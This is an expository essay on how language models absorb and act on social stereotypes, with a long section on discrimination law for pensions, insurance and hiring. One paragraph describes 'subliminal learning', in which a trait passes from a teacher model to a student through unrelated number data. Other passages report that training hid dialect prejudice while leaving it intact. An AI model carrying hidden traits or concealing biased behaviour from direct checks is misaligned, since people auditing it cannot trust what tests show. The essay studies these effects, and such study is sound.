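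Training a language model on generated text can shift its bias in different directions, depending on the model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 over several rounds on an equal mix of real biographies and ones it had written itself. The salaries it recommended rose for men and fell for women, and it became less accurate at identifying professions for everyone. In a separate experiment, generated examples raised the salaries GPT-4o-mini recommended for women and lowered those for men. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training had already inclined GPT-4o-mini to favour women, and that its own examples strengthened this tendency. To reduce bias, they tried warning the model that a text might be biased, masking words that identify a group, and changing the training loss. Each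 helped on some tasks but not all.

A developer may not notice such a change. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model for five rounds on biographies that it had completed itself. A score for the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised their professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model's perplexity, a measure based on log loss, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but this means little because the researchers measured it on each round's generated text, which may simply have become more predictable. A general knowledge test would have alerted a developer to a problem, since the model's score fell from 42% to 32%. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose at first and then returned almost to where it began. This was hardly a recovery, because by then the model was doing no better than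 guessing on the knowledge test.

A trait can also pass between models through data that never mention it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. In one test, a student named the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50% of answers under the original instructions and in 20% under instructions that called the model ChatGPT, compared with 9% before training.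 Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training method is secret. A preference for an animal is very different from a stereotype about people, so these results are weak evidence that social biases spread in the same way.

### When feedback corrects the pattern

Acting on a prediction can also make it false, sometimes on purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. Perdomo and colleagues note that sending police to a predicted crime location may deter the crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. When prevention succeeds, the new records will make the people or places that received help look as if they had never been at risk, which is a problem for retraining.

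An employer's mistaken opinion of a group is most likely to last when it is low enough to stop the employer from hiring members of that group. Suppose an employer hires from a group only if it expects at least 70% of the recruits to do well, and the true figure is 80%. If it expects 75%, it will hire some, see the results and raise its estimate. If it expects 60%, it will hire nobody and never learn that its estimate was too low. An employer that overrates a group will discover its mistake, because it keeps hiring from the group and seeing the results.

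A rule that makes employers hire from the group can supply the missing evidence. This works best when employers' low opinion of the group is wrong. In Coate and Loury's model, that opinion is accurate, so the first new recruits would confirm it. Employers would change their minds only if more workers responded by training.

*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) found that subsidies for hiring disfavoured workers almost eliminated discrimination in a simple laboratory labour market. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) examined real American workplaces that came under federal affirmative-action rules and later left them. The firms were government contractors between 1978 and 2004. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees rose by 0.8 percentage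 points on average, and it kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying.

The increase is small, but its persistence is hard to explain if employers were only complying with the rules. Miller proposes that the rules led firms to invest in better ways of screening applicants, which they kept using. If so, these firms may have learned more about individual applicants without changing their opinion of the group. Carmody, who summarised the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, notes that the data could not rule out other explanations.

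## Whether the associations can be removed, and what is lost

If acting on an association causes harm, a developer could try to delete the association from the model. In the summer of 2016, one group of researchers published a method for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings. A month later, another group argued that removal would destroy useful knowledge, and that a system should keep its associations but learn when not to act on them.

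### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on these vectors completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers worried that a search engine using the vectors to find computer science students might rank John's web page above an otherwise identical page of Mary's, because computing words lie closer to "John" than to "Mary".

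Their method has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Subtract "he" from "she", "man" from "woman" and so on for ten pairs of words. The differences point roughly the same way, and a standard statistical technique finds the direction they have most in common.
2. Neutralise. Remove that direction from every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse".
3. Equalise. Adjust pairs such as "he" and "she" so that the two words differ only along the gender direction. Every neutral word is then equally close to both.

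If $g$ is the gender direction and $w$ is a word's vector (both of length 1), the second step replaces $w$ with

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The numerator subtracts the part of the vector that lies along $g$, and dividing by the denominator restores the length to 1. In an invented embedding with three coordinates, where the first is the gender direction, "she" is at (1, 0, 0), "he" at (−1, 0, 0) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The similarity of "nurse" is then 0.6 to "she" and −0.6 to "he". Neutralising moves "nurse" to (0, 1, 0), and both similarities become zero.

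Someone still has to decide which words should keep their association with gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They admit that such choices are partly subjective. "Rabbi", for instance, is a hard case because some Jewish congregations have women rabbis.

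In a test of the method, the embedding generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and ten online workers judged each one. Most of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the change and in 6% afterwards. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the new ones gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embeddings hardly changed.

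The researchers point out that equalising can remove useful distinctions between words. For example, to "grandfather" a regulation means to exempt existing cases from it, and "grandmother" has no such meaning. Equalising makes the two words differ only in gender, so the embedding loses that distinction. A gentler version of the method preserves more of the original distances between words but removes less of the stereotyping.

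Bolukbasi and colleagues also accept that the link between programmers and men could be a useful statistic in some applications, but they advise developers to "err on the side of neutrality" because software could amplify stereotypes.

### Keeping the association and changing the action

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took the opposite view in their 2016 draft, writing that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A historian studying old job advertisements needs the link between jobs and gender that a recruiter should ignore. Editing the embedding affects both, because it changes the information in the system before anyone has decided what to use the system for. They compare this to altering a person's perception of the world instead of their behaviour, and call it "fairness through blindness".

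The researchers also objected that prejudice can return through proxies, and that people disagree about what counts as a prejudice and change their views over time. For example, embeddings associate mental illness with unpleasant words more strongly than they do physical illness, and it is unclear who should decide whether to correct that.

They suggested that machines should learn restraint much as children do. A child absorbs stereotypes from language but also hears explicit rules, such as that prejudice is bad or that women no longer have to stay at home. The draft cites a laboratory study in which people's scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how cooperatively they treated others. The draft doesn't explain how to build a machine with this kind of restraint, and it calls for a long research programme involving ethicists and cognitive scientists.

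Narayanan, one of the draft's three authors, repeated the argument in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, where he wrote that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". In the comments, Hal Daumé III objected that maleness may correlate with the word "doctor" but isn't part of its meaning. Joanna Bryson, another of the draft's authors, answered that a word's meaning is simply the set of expectations people have about its use. By Bryson's definition, any edit to those expectations harms meaning, which makes the claim true but less alarming. In practice, the loss matters if someone needs the lost information. The unchanged test scores don't settle this, because those tests measure whether related words are close together and whether analogies work, not who did which job, which a historian would want to know.

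### What remained after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information was still there, although both groups had assumed that the method removed most of it. Neutralising breaks the link between "nurse" and "she", but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which are also associated with women. If "receptionist" is at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) in the invented embedding, its similarity to "nurse" is 0.87 before neutralising and 0.80 after.

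Gonen and Goldberg tested this method and a later one by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which trains GloVe to concentrate gender in a single coordinate that users can drop. In one experiment, a program sorted the 500 words that originally leaned most towards women and the 500 that leaned most towards men into two clusters by position alone. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time in either experiment.

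| | Clusters that match the original lean | Correct guesses by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, original | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| word2vec, after neutralising and equalising | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| GloVe, original | 100% | 98.7% |
| GloVe, after Zhao's method | 85.6% | 96.5% |

These were the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so the results would probably be weaker for ordinary ones. Some of the words also cluster for good reason. "Nurse" and "caregiver" both concern looking after people, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" belong together even though both lean male. To remove the clusters, a developer would have to push such words apart, which would damage their meaning in the way Caliskan-Islam and colleagues predicted.

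Gonen and Goldberg worry most about a program that learns from past hiring decisions. It could favour words typical of men's résumés without any reference to gender, as Amazon's tool did. They didn't build such a program, but their classifier shows that the debiased vectors still contain plenty of information it could use.

A proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues helps to reconcile the two results. Under certain conditions, removing the gender direction is equivalent to training on text in which every other word is equally associated with, say, "man" and "woman". So the method can work exactly as intended for the pairs that define the direction. The guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs, such as "policeman" and "policewoman", or to all the indirect traces of gender in the vocabulary. It also holds only if the vectors keep their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues first set them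 all to 1.

### Models that pass direct tests

Modern language models calculate a new vector for a word in each sentence, so there is no single entry for "nurse" to edit. Developers have relied heavily on training the models to give unprejudiced answers. This resembles what Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed, since the model keeps its associations and learns not to express them. Results so far suggest that it learns this only for some kinds of question.

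*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Bai and colleagues, tested models that reject stereotypes when asked about them directly. Each model had to pair every word in a list with one of two other words, a task described in *Could you be wrong* (2025) and similar to the tests by Apsel and Jones. Most paired the words in stereotyped ways.

A pairing is weak evidence of prejudice by itself, because a model forced to match "nurse" with a man's or a woman's name may just be making the more likely guess. So Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions about people. The pairings predicted those decisions better than distances between embeddings did, and the bias was clearest when the models had to compare people instead of judging one person.

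*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 on a version of the pairing test for medical topics, where 0 means no bias. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and ChatGPT-4o 0.45, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. The study suggests that more capable models learn stereotypes more deeply. A simpler explanation is that a very small model makes more random pairings, which would pull its score towards zero.

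### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence of hidden associations. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

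They compared the results with a series of studies, begun in 1933, of the adjectives that Americans associate with different groups. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Across the models, agreement with the human stereotypes was highest for those recorded in 1933 and close to chance for those recorded in 2012.

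When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, while the strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Both models had been trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hid the prejudice without reducing it, and that making models larger didn't reduce it either.

African American English also affected the models' decisions. They were slightly less likely to match its speakers with a job of any kind. They linked the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

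The pattern in jobs may be partly accurate, since discrimination has kept many African Americans out of the professions. But that can't explain the other patterns, because using a dialect doesn't make anyone stupid and a defendant's grammar has no bearing on the right sentence for murder. Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not fully reproduce the effect, so the models weren't simply reacting to non-standard English.

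Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) rate 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English versions written by paid workers. The models scored each text from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated the texts separately, they generally favoured the standard version, with small to moderate gaps. When they saw both versions together, most of the gaps grew. DeepSeek's grew by an average of 52%.

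Part of the gap may reflect style, because a casual tweet can reasonably score lower for sophistication than a tidied-up version. A lower score for intelligence is harder to justify when the two tweets say the same thing. Software that ranks job applicants against one another makes the same kind of side-by-side comparison as the test.

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from LLaMA by training it to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap on half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the training narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but results varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

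### Associations with nobody in particular

Some associations affect a model's answers about a person even when they have nothing to do with that person. Chen and colleagues showed this in base models with the cosmetics-store example, and they also tested models after further training, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first used harmless prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". In all nine models, mentioning one man's favourite animal tended to make the food named for the other man closer in meaning to that animal. In four of the models, this effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same man.

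The researchers then used 124 things with a gender stereotype, such as ballet or a hardware store, and asked for the likely gender of someone who had only come across one of them. Mentioning a stereotypically female thing raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the things, the shift was 73% as large as when the person took part in the activity or shopped at the store.

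This is a problem for both sides of the 2016 dispute. A developer can't list every word that is even slightly associated with gender, so deletion will always be incomplete. But a system that keeps its associations has to identify which ones are relevant to the person it is assessing, and these models often failed to do so.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones do better on some tests, as Cohen and Kincaid found with GPT-5, but not on all. For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 recent models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a high income, and left the model to invent the others. The researchers looked for traits that appeared at least twice as often as usual alongside the fixed one, and 247 people in Britain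 judged whether each link reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and more capable models did no better. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and ten tended to make rich characters Jewish. Yet Claude Opus had scored 99.7% on an older multiple-choice test of bias.

A link can count as harmful in this study and still be accurate. Three models gave women administrative jobs disproportionately often, and women are also overrepresented in those jobs in the real workforce. Doubling the frequency of a rare trait can also be a small change in absolute terms. Most of the researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells tests of this kind and so has an interest in showing that older tests miss problems. Even so, the stories show that a model can score almost perfectly on a direct test and still have the associations.

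### When groups really do differ

Developers can also suppress associations too much. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini was generating historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse Nazis.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, treat the pictures as one example of a wider failure to separate prejudice from legitimate distinctions. They mention that Claude wrongly said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. They also reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating every group alike. A model could do well on those tests by ignoring group differences.

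Their own test has eight parts with 2,000 questions each. Four parts concern facts, including American law, grounds for asylum and who works in which occupation. The other four concern values, such as whether a stereotype is more harmful when it targets one group than another. The right answer distinguishes between the groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. A typical legal question describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it may forbid an applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

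The researchers calculate two scores:

$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{N}\qquad\text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+E}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions in which the groups differ, $A$ is the number of those in which the model picks the right group, and $E$ is the number of questions in which it picks a group when it should treat them alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 300 of 1,000 where it should treat them alike. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/900, or 0.67, for contextual awareness. A model that guesses scores one third on both.

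Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The researchers then added four debiasing instructions from other studies, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. On the three larger models they tried, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because a model told to avoid bias became less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to make distinctions where they shouldn't.

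The drop was largest on the questions about values, where the right answer is open to dispute. One part of the test assumes that employers should try harder to recruit under-represented groups into certain occupations, but someone who opposes such efforts would call the debiased answer an improvement. One of the four instructions also states that considering any protected characteristic is illegal, so a model that ignored group differences was partly following that instruction. Neither point justifies the factual errors, such as denying that women are over-represented in an occupation where they are.

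The test doesn't cover medical differences between groups, where a similar error could do more damage. For example, a chatbot that gave men and women the same advice about a disease that affects them differently would put their health at risk.

### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can change the training data, the model's internal representation, its output or the rule for making decisions.

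Developers can try to remove an association by changing the training data. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommend choosing texts with as little prejudice as possible, and developers can also rebalance the texts, as in the example of the sentences about nurses. However, filtering also discards everything else in the rejected documents, and rebalancing teaches the model false frequencies. Developers also have to make these changes before training, when they may not know what customers will use the model for.

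Editing the representation takes less computation because it doesn't always require retraining, and one edit reaches every product that uses the vectors. It suits a narrow task such as ranking web pages, where nobody needs the link between programming and men. But the developer has to name the unwanted association in advance and will probably leave indirect traces of it behind. The edit also removes the association for users who need it.

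The output is the easiest thing to change, and a designer can change it differently for each task. For the Turkish sentence about a doctor, Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This avoids guessing without denying any fact, but a user must be there to choose. General instructions are less dependable. In Le Jeune and colleagues' study, forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Instructions can also make a model deny real differences, and training on answers can leave a prejudice intact but hidden from direct questions.

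Changing the decision rule comes closest to what Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wanted. An employer could use a language model to extract qualifications from each application and then score them by a fixed rule that ignores writing style. If the model has to judge the applications itself, the dialect experiments suggest that it should rate them one at a time. The employer would lose any useful information that the rule excludes, and some of the qualifications could still be proxies. Someone also has to write and check a rule for every use. The maker of a general chatbot can't do that in advance, because one customer may use it to rank job applicants and another to study old job advertisements.

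## How discrimination law treats true generalizations

Courts and legislatures have decided whether people may act on accurate group statistics in pensions, insurance and hiring, and their answers differ by trait, industry and country. A lawful practice can still be wrong, so the law doesn't settle the moral dispute, but each rule resembles one of the positions in it.

### Women's pensions

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to contribute 14.84% more to their pensions than comparable men. Mortality tables and the department's own experience showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, so their pensions would cost more. The US Supreme Court held in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate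 against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The US Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average, but reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it doesn't fit. Many of the women would die younger than the average man, after taking home less pay throughout their careers and getting nothing back for it.

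The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court agreed that they would, to some extent, but pointed out that group insurance always works this way. Healthy workers subsidise the medical care of sick ones, for example. In this case the subsidy would have been small for each man, because there were five men for every woman. Suppose men paid $100 a month and women $114.84. If everyone paid the same amount, raising the same total would take about $102.47 each. Each man would pay $2.47 more and each woman would save $12.37.

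The Court also noted that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, and that Congress had banned classification by both race and sex. It warned that people easily take separate mortality tables for men and women as proof of innate differences, although men's heavier smoking may explain part of the gap.

Chief Justice Burger's dissent contains the strongest argument for the department. An employer who doubts that women are strong enough for a job can test each applicant, but no test shows when a particular employee will die. Burger thought employers should be free to use reliable group figures when they cannot get information about individuals. Phelps's employer with a worthless test is in the same position. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating someone as an individual would also support Burger, since it requires only that we use all the relevant information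 reasonably available.

The majority's rule is closer to the older principle that we shouldn't judge people by their group. It avoids Beeghly's problem of absurdity because it covers only a short list of traits, so Title VII doesn't stop an employer from generalising about smokers, for example.

The Court also limited the effect of its ruling. It refused the women back pay, partly because a sudden debt could have ruined pension funds that had relied on the tables. It added that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where insurers could still give women smaller monthly payments. Burger thought that allowing this came close to contradicting the ruling.

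### Insurance prices in the European Union

A 2004 European directive prohibited sex-based differences in individuals' insurance premiums and benefits. But it let member states make exceptions where "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged Belgium's exception for life insurance. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, two men joined the case because they had to pay more than women of the same age.

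In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the power to make exceptions, effective 21 December 2012. Its reasoning was narrower than the American court's. The directive was based on the assumption that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's purpose. The judges did not rule that accurate statistics can never justify different prices.

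The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) state that insurers may still use sex to calculate how much money to hold in reserve, to target advertising and to interpret medical information. Employers' pension schemes fall under a separate directive, which lets them pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justify the difference. This is nearly the reverse of the position after Manhart, which restricted employers but not insurers.

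### What happened to premiums

The British government had forecast that young women's car insurance might go up by as much as 25% a year and men's might fall by 10%, according to HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019). But after one month, the price-comparison company Uswitch (2013) reported that premiums for women aged 17 and 18 had already risen by 50%. Across all ages, women's premiums had risen by 8% and men's had fallen by 6%, which reduced the gap between them from 14% to 2%.

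Another comparison site, GoCompare, had less alarming results from seven million quotes over the following year. Premiums had fallen by £146 overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 were paying more, by £9 (Newcastle University, 2016). But a general fall in prices could have hidden the ruling's effect, since young women's premiums might also have fallen without the ruling.

According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2015), car insurance in Sweden became about 10% more expensive for young women and correspondingly cheaper for young men. In Italy, young women's premiums rose by up to 18% and young men's fell by 10%. The Commission judged the overall effect on the market to be very limited, but warned that there was little evidence.

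HM Treasury later couldn't isolate the effect of the ruling, partly because insurers had found new ways to assess risk. Many now offer devices that record how a customer drives, which let safer drivers pay less. In Phelps's formula, too, better information about an individual reduces the weight given to the group average.

California also banned insurers from using sex to set car insurance prices. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) estimates that the ban narrowed the gap between men's and women's prices by six percentage points. Young men paid less and young women paid more. Only a few other states have such a ban, according to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024).

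Hellman's argument about compounding injustice can't easily explain these bans. Young men pay more because they have more accidents, and no earlier injustice to men seems to cause those accidents. The principle in Manhart fits better, because a careful young man can complain that the average doesn't describe him. The cost of respecting his complaint falls largely on young women, who are safer drivers on average.

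### Proxies for sex

Insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex if these are what the European Commission calls "true risk factors in their own right". Engine power plausibly qualifies, but a customer's shoe size would not. Even a true risk factor can partly act as a proxy for sex once an insurer removes sex from its formula.

In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) studied about 37,700 policies that a German insurer had in 2011, before the ban on pricing by sex. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's averaged 59. When the researchers removed sex from the pricing model, other factors took over part of its role for young and old drivers, especially young women. The effect was negligible at other ages.

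They compared this with a method by Pope and Sydnor that prevents the substitution. The insurer first fits a model that includes sex, so that engine power gets only the weight it has among drivers of the same sex. It then calculates prices by giving every driver the average value for sex. At the invented bank with two postcodes, this method would give every applicant a score of 85%, because the postcode predicts nothing once the model includes the group. Deleting the group left a gap of 3.6 points.

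The method predicts less accurately than simple deletion, so an insurer has little reason to choose it unless the law requires it. The insurer also has to record the trait it isn't supposed to charge people for.

### Age

European insurers may still charge people different prices based on age, which the EU did not regulate when the European Commission published its guidelines. In a survey that the guidelines cite, at least half of the responding industry bodies and authorities said insurers used age to assess risk in life, health, car and travel insurance.

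One possible justification is that everyone who lives long enough will be both a young driver and an old one, so the extra charges for age even out over a lifetime. Charges based on sex don't even out this way, because most people never change sex. This can't be the whole explanation, because the guidelines also left insurers free to use disability. Customers also don't seem to distinguish between age and sex as the law does. Aseervatham and colleagues cite a survey in five European countries in which these were the two least accepted reasons for charging people different prices.

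American employment law protects workers from age discrimination only from the age of 40. An employer may not reject a 60-year-old applicant on the grounds that older workers are, on average, closer to retirement, but an insurer may charge the same person more for life insurance because of their age.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

The Los Angeles department engaged in what American lawyers call disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It doesn't require hostility. Using a program that never receives the attribute usually doesn't count as disparate treatment, unless someone chose its inputs in order to exclude a group.

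Such a program can still have a disparate impact, the legal term for when a neutral rule excludes one group much more than another. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, many of whom had gone to inferior segregated schools. The company couldn't show that the diploma had anything to do with the work.

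A disparate-impact case against an employer has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a practice has a markedly unequal effect, often with the four-fifths test.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by identifying a less exclusionary practice that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

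Eidelson distinguishes a weak and a strong version of disparate-impact law. Suppose 82% of the people hired on one program's advice do well, compared with 81% for a second program that recommends twice as many Black applicants. Under the weak version, the employer may keep the first program because it serves the business best. Under the strong version, the employer must also show that the extra percentage point is worth the harm of excluding more Black applicants. The weak version is close to the accuracy view, and the strong version fits Eidelson's own concern about patterned inequality. Hellman instead sees disparate-impact law as a way to stop employers from compounding past injustice.

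### When a model predicts the job outcome

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the business-necessity defence could protect many of the programs that critics worry about. If a hiring model predicts an outcome that matters to the job, such as sales or length of service, the employer has a good argument that the model is job-related. But the model may predict well because past exclusion left some applicants with weaker skills or fewer contacts. These applicants may also struggle at the third step of a disparate-impact case, where they must show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs, since a model that recommends more of them may predict less well.

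The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that an employer shouldn't be able to defend a model just by showing that it correlates with the outcome. Developers choose a model because it has that correlation in their data, so the defence is circular. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and that the relationship it relies on is meaningful for the job.

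Pymetrics's models might well fail Kim's test, since resemblance to an employer's current staff is by itself weak evidence of who would do the work well. A label as poor as the health program's use of costs should fail too. But a model that uses relevant skills to predict a fair measure of performance could pass the test and still reject Aliyah because of her underfunded school. Barocas and Selbst's argument holds for that case, and a court would need something like Eidelson's strong version to reach a different result.

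The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race. So an employer who wants more equal results has to find a different test or different inputs.

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2024 several federal agencies said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* that existing discrimination law applies to automated systems. They noted that these systems can discriminate by correlating other data with protected attributes.

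President Trump reversed the policy on disparate impact a year later. His executive order of 23 April 2025 aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's rationale is that the threat of such cases all but forces employers to consider race and balance their workforces by it, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), Trump told agencies to make these cases a low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money.

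Federal agencies moved away from disparate-impact standards in 2026. In June, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its powers (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The health department has also removed the standard from its Title VI rules (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

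An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII. The order matters more under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce that law's disparate-impact rules. That left enforcement to the agencies that are now withdrawing the rules.

Fair-lending rules are in dispute. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact under its fair-lending rule, and it later removed or narrowed three of the rule's protections. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn the changes on 29 October 2026, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To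 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The order's reasoning resembles the accuracy view, since both deny that unequal results are unfair in themselves. But someone who cares about accuracy has a reason to want disparate-impact cases brought, because the business-necessity defence is one of the few rules that make an employer prove that a selection method works. Without such cases, an employer can use a program that favours applicants for their bookshelves and never have to justify it.

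### State laws and the Workday litigation

The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* points out that states can keep their own rules, though the order also told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides them. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its employment discrimination law to automated decisions, including neutral ones with unequal effects.

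New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it does not require proof that the tools predict job performance. Narayanan's complaint about vendors therefore also applies to the city's law.

The best-known American case over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies screening software to many employers, in a federal court in California, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, reasoning that Workday might be legally responsible as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

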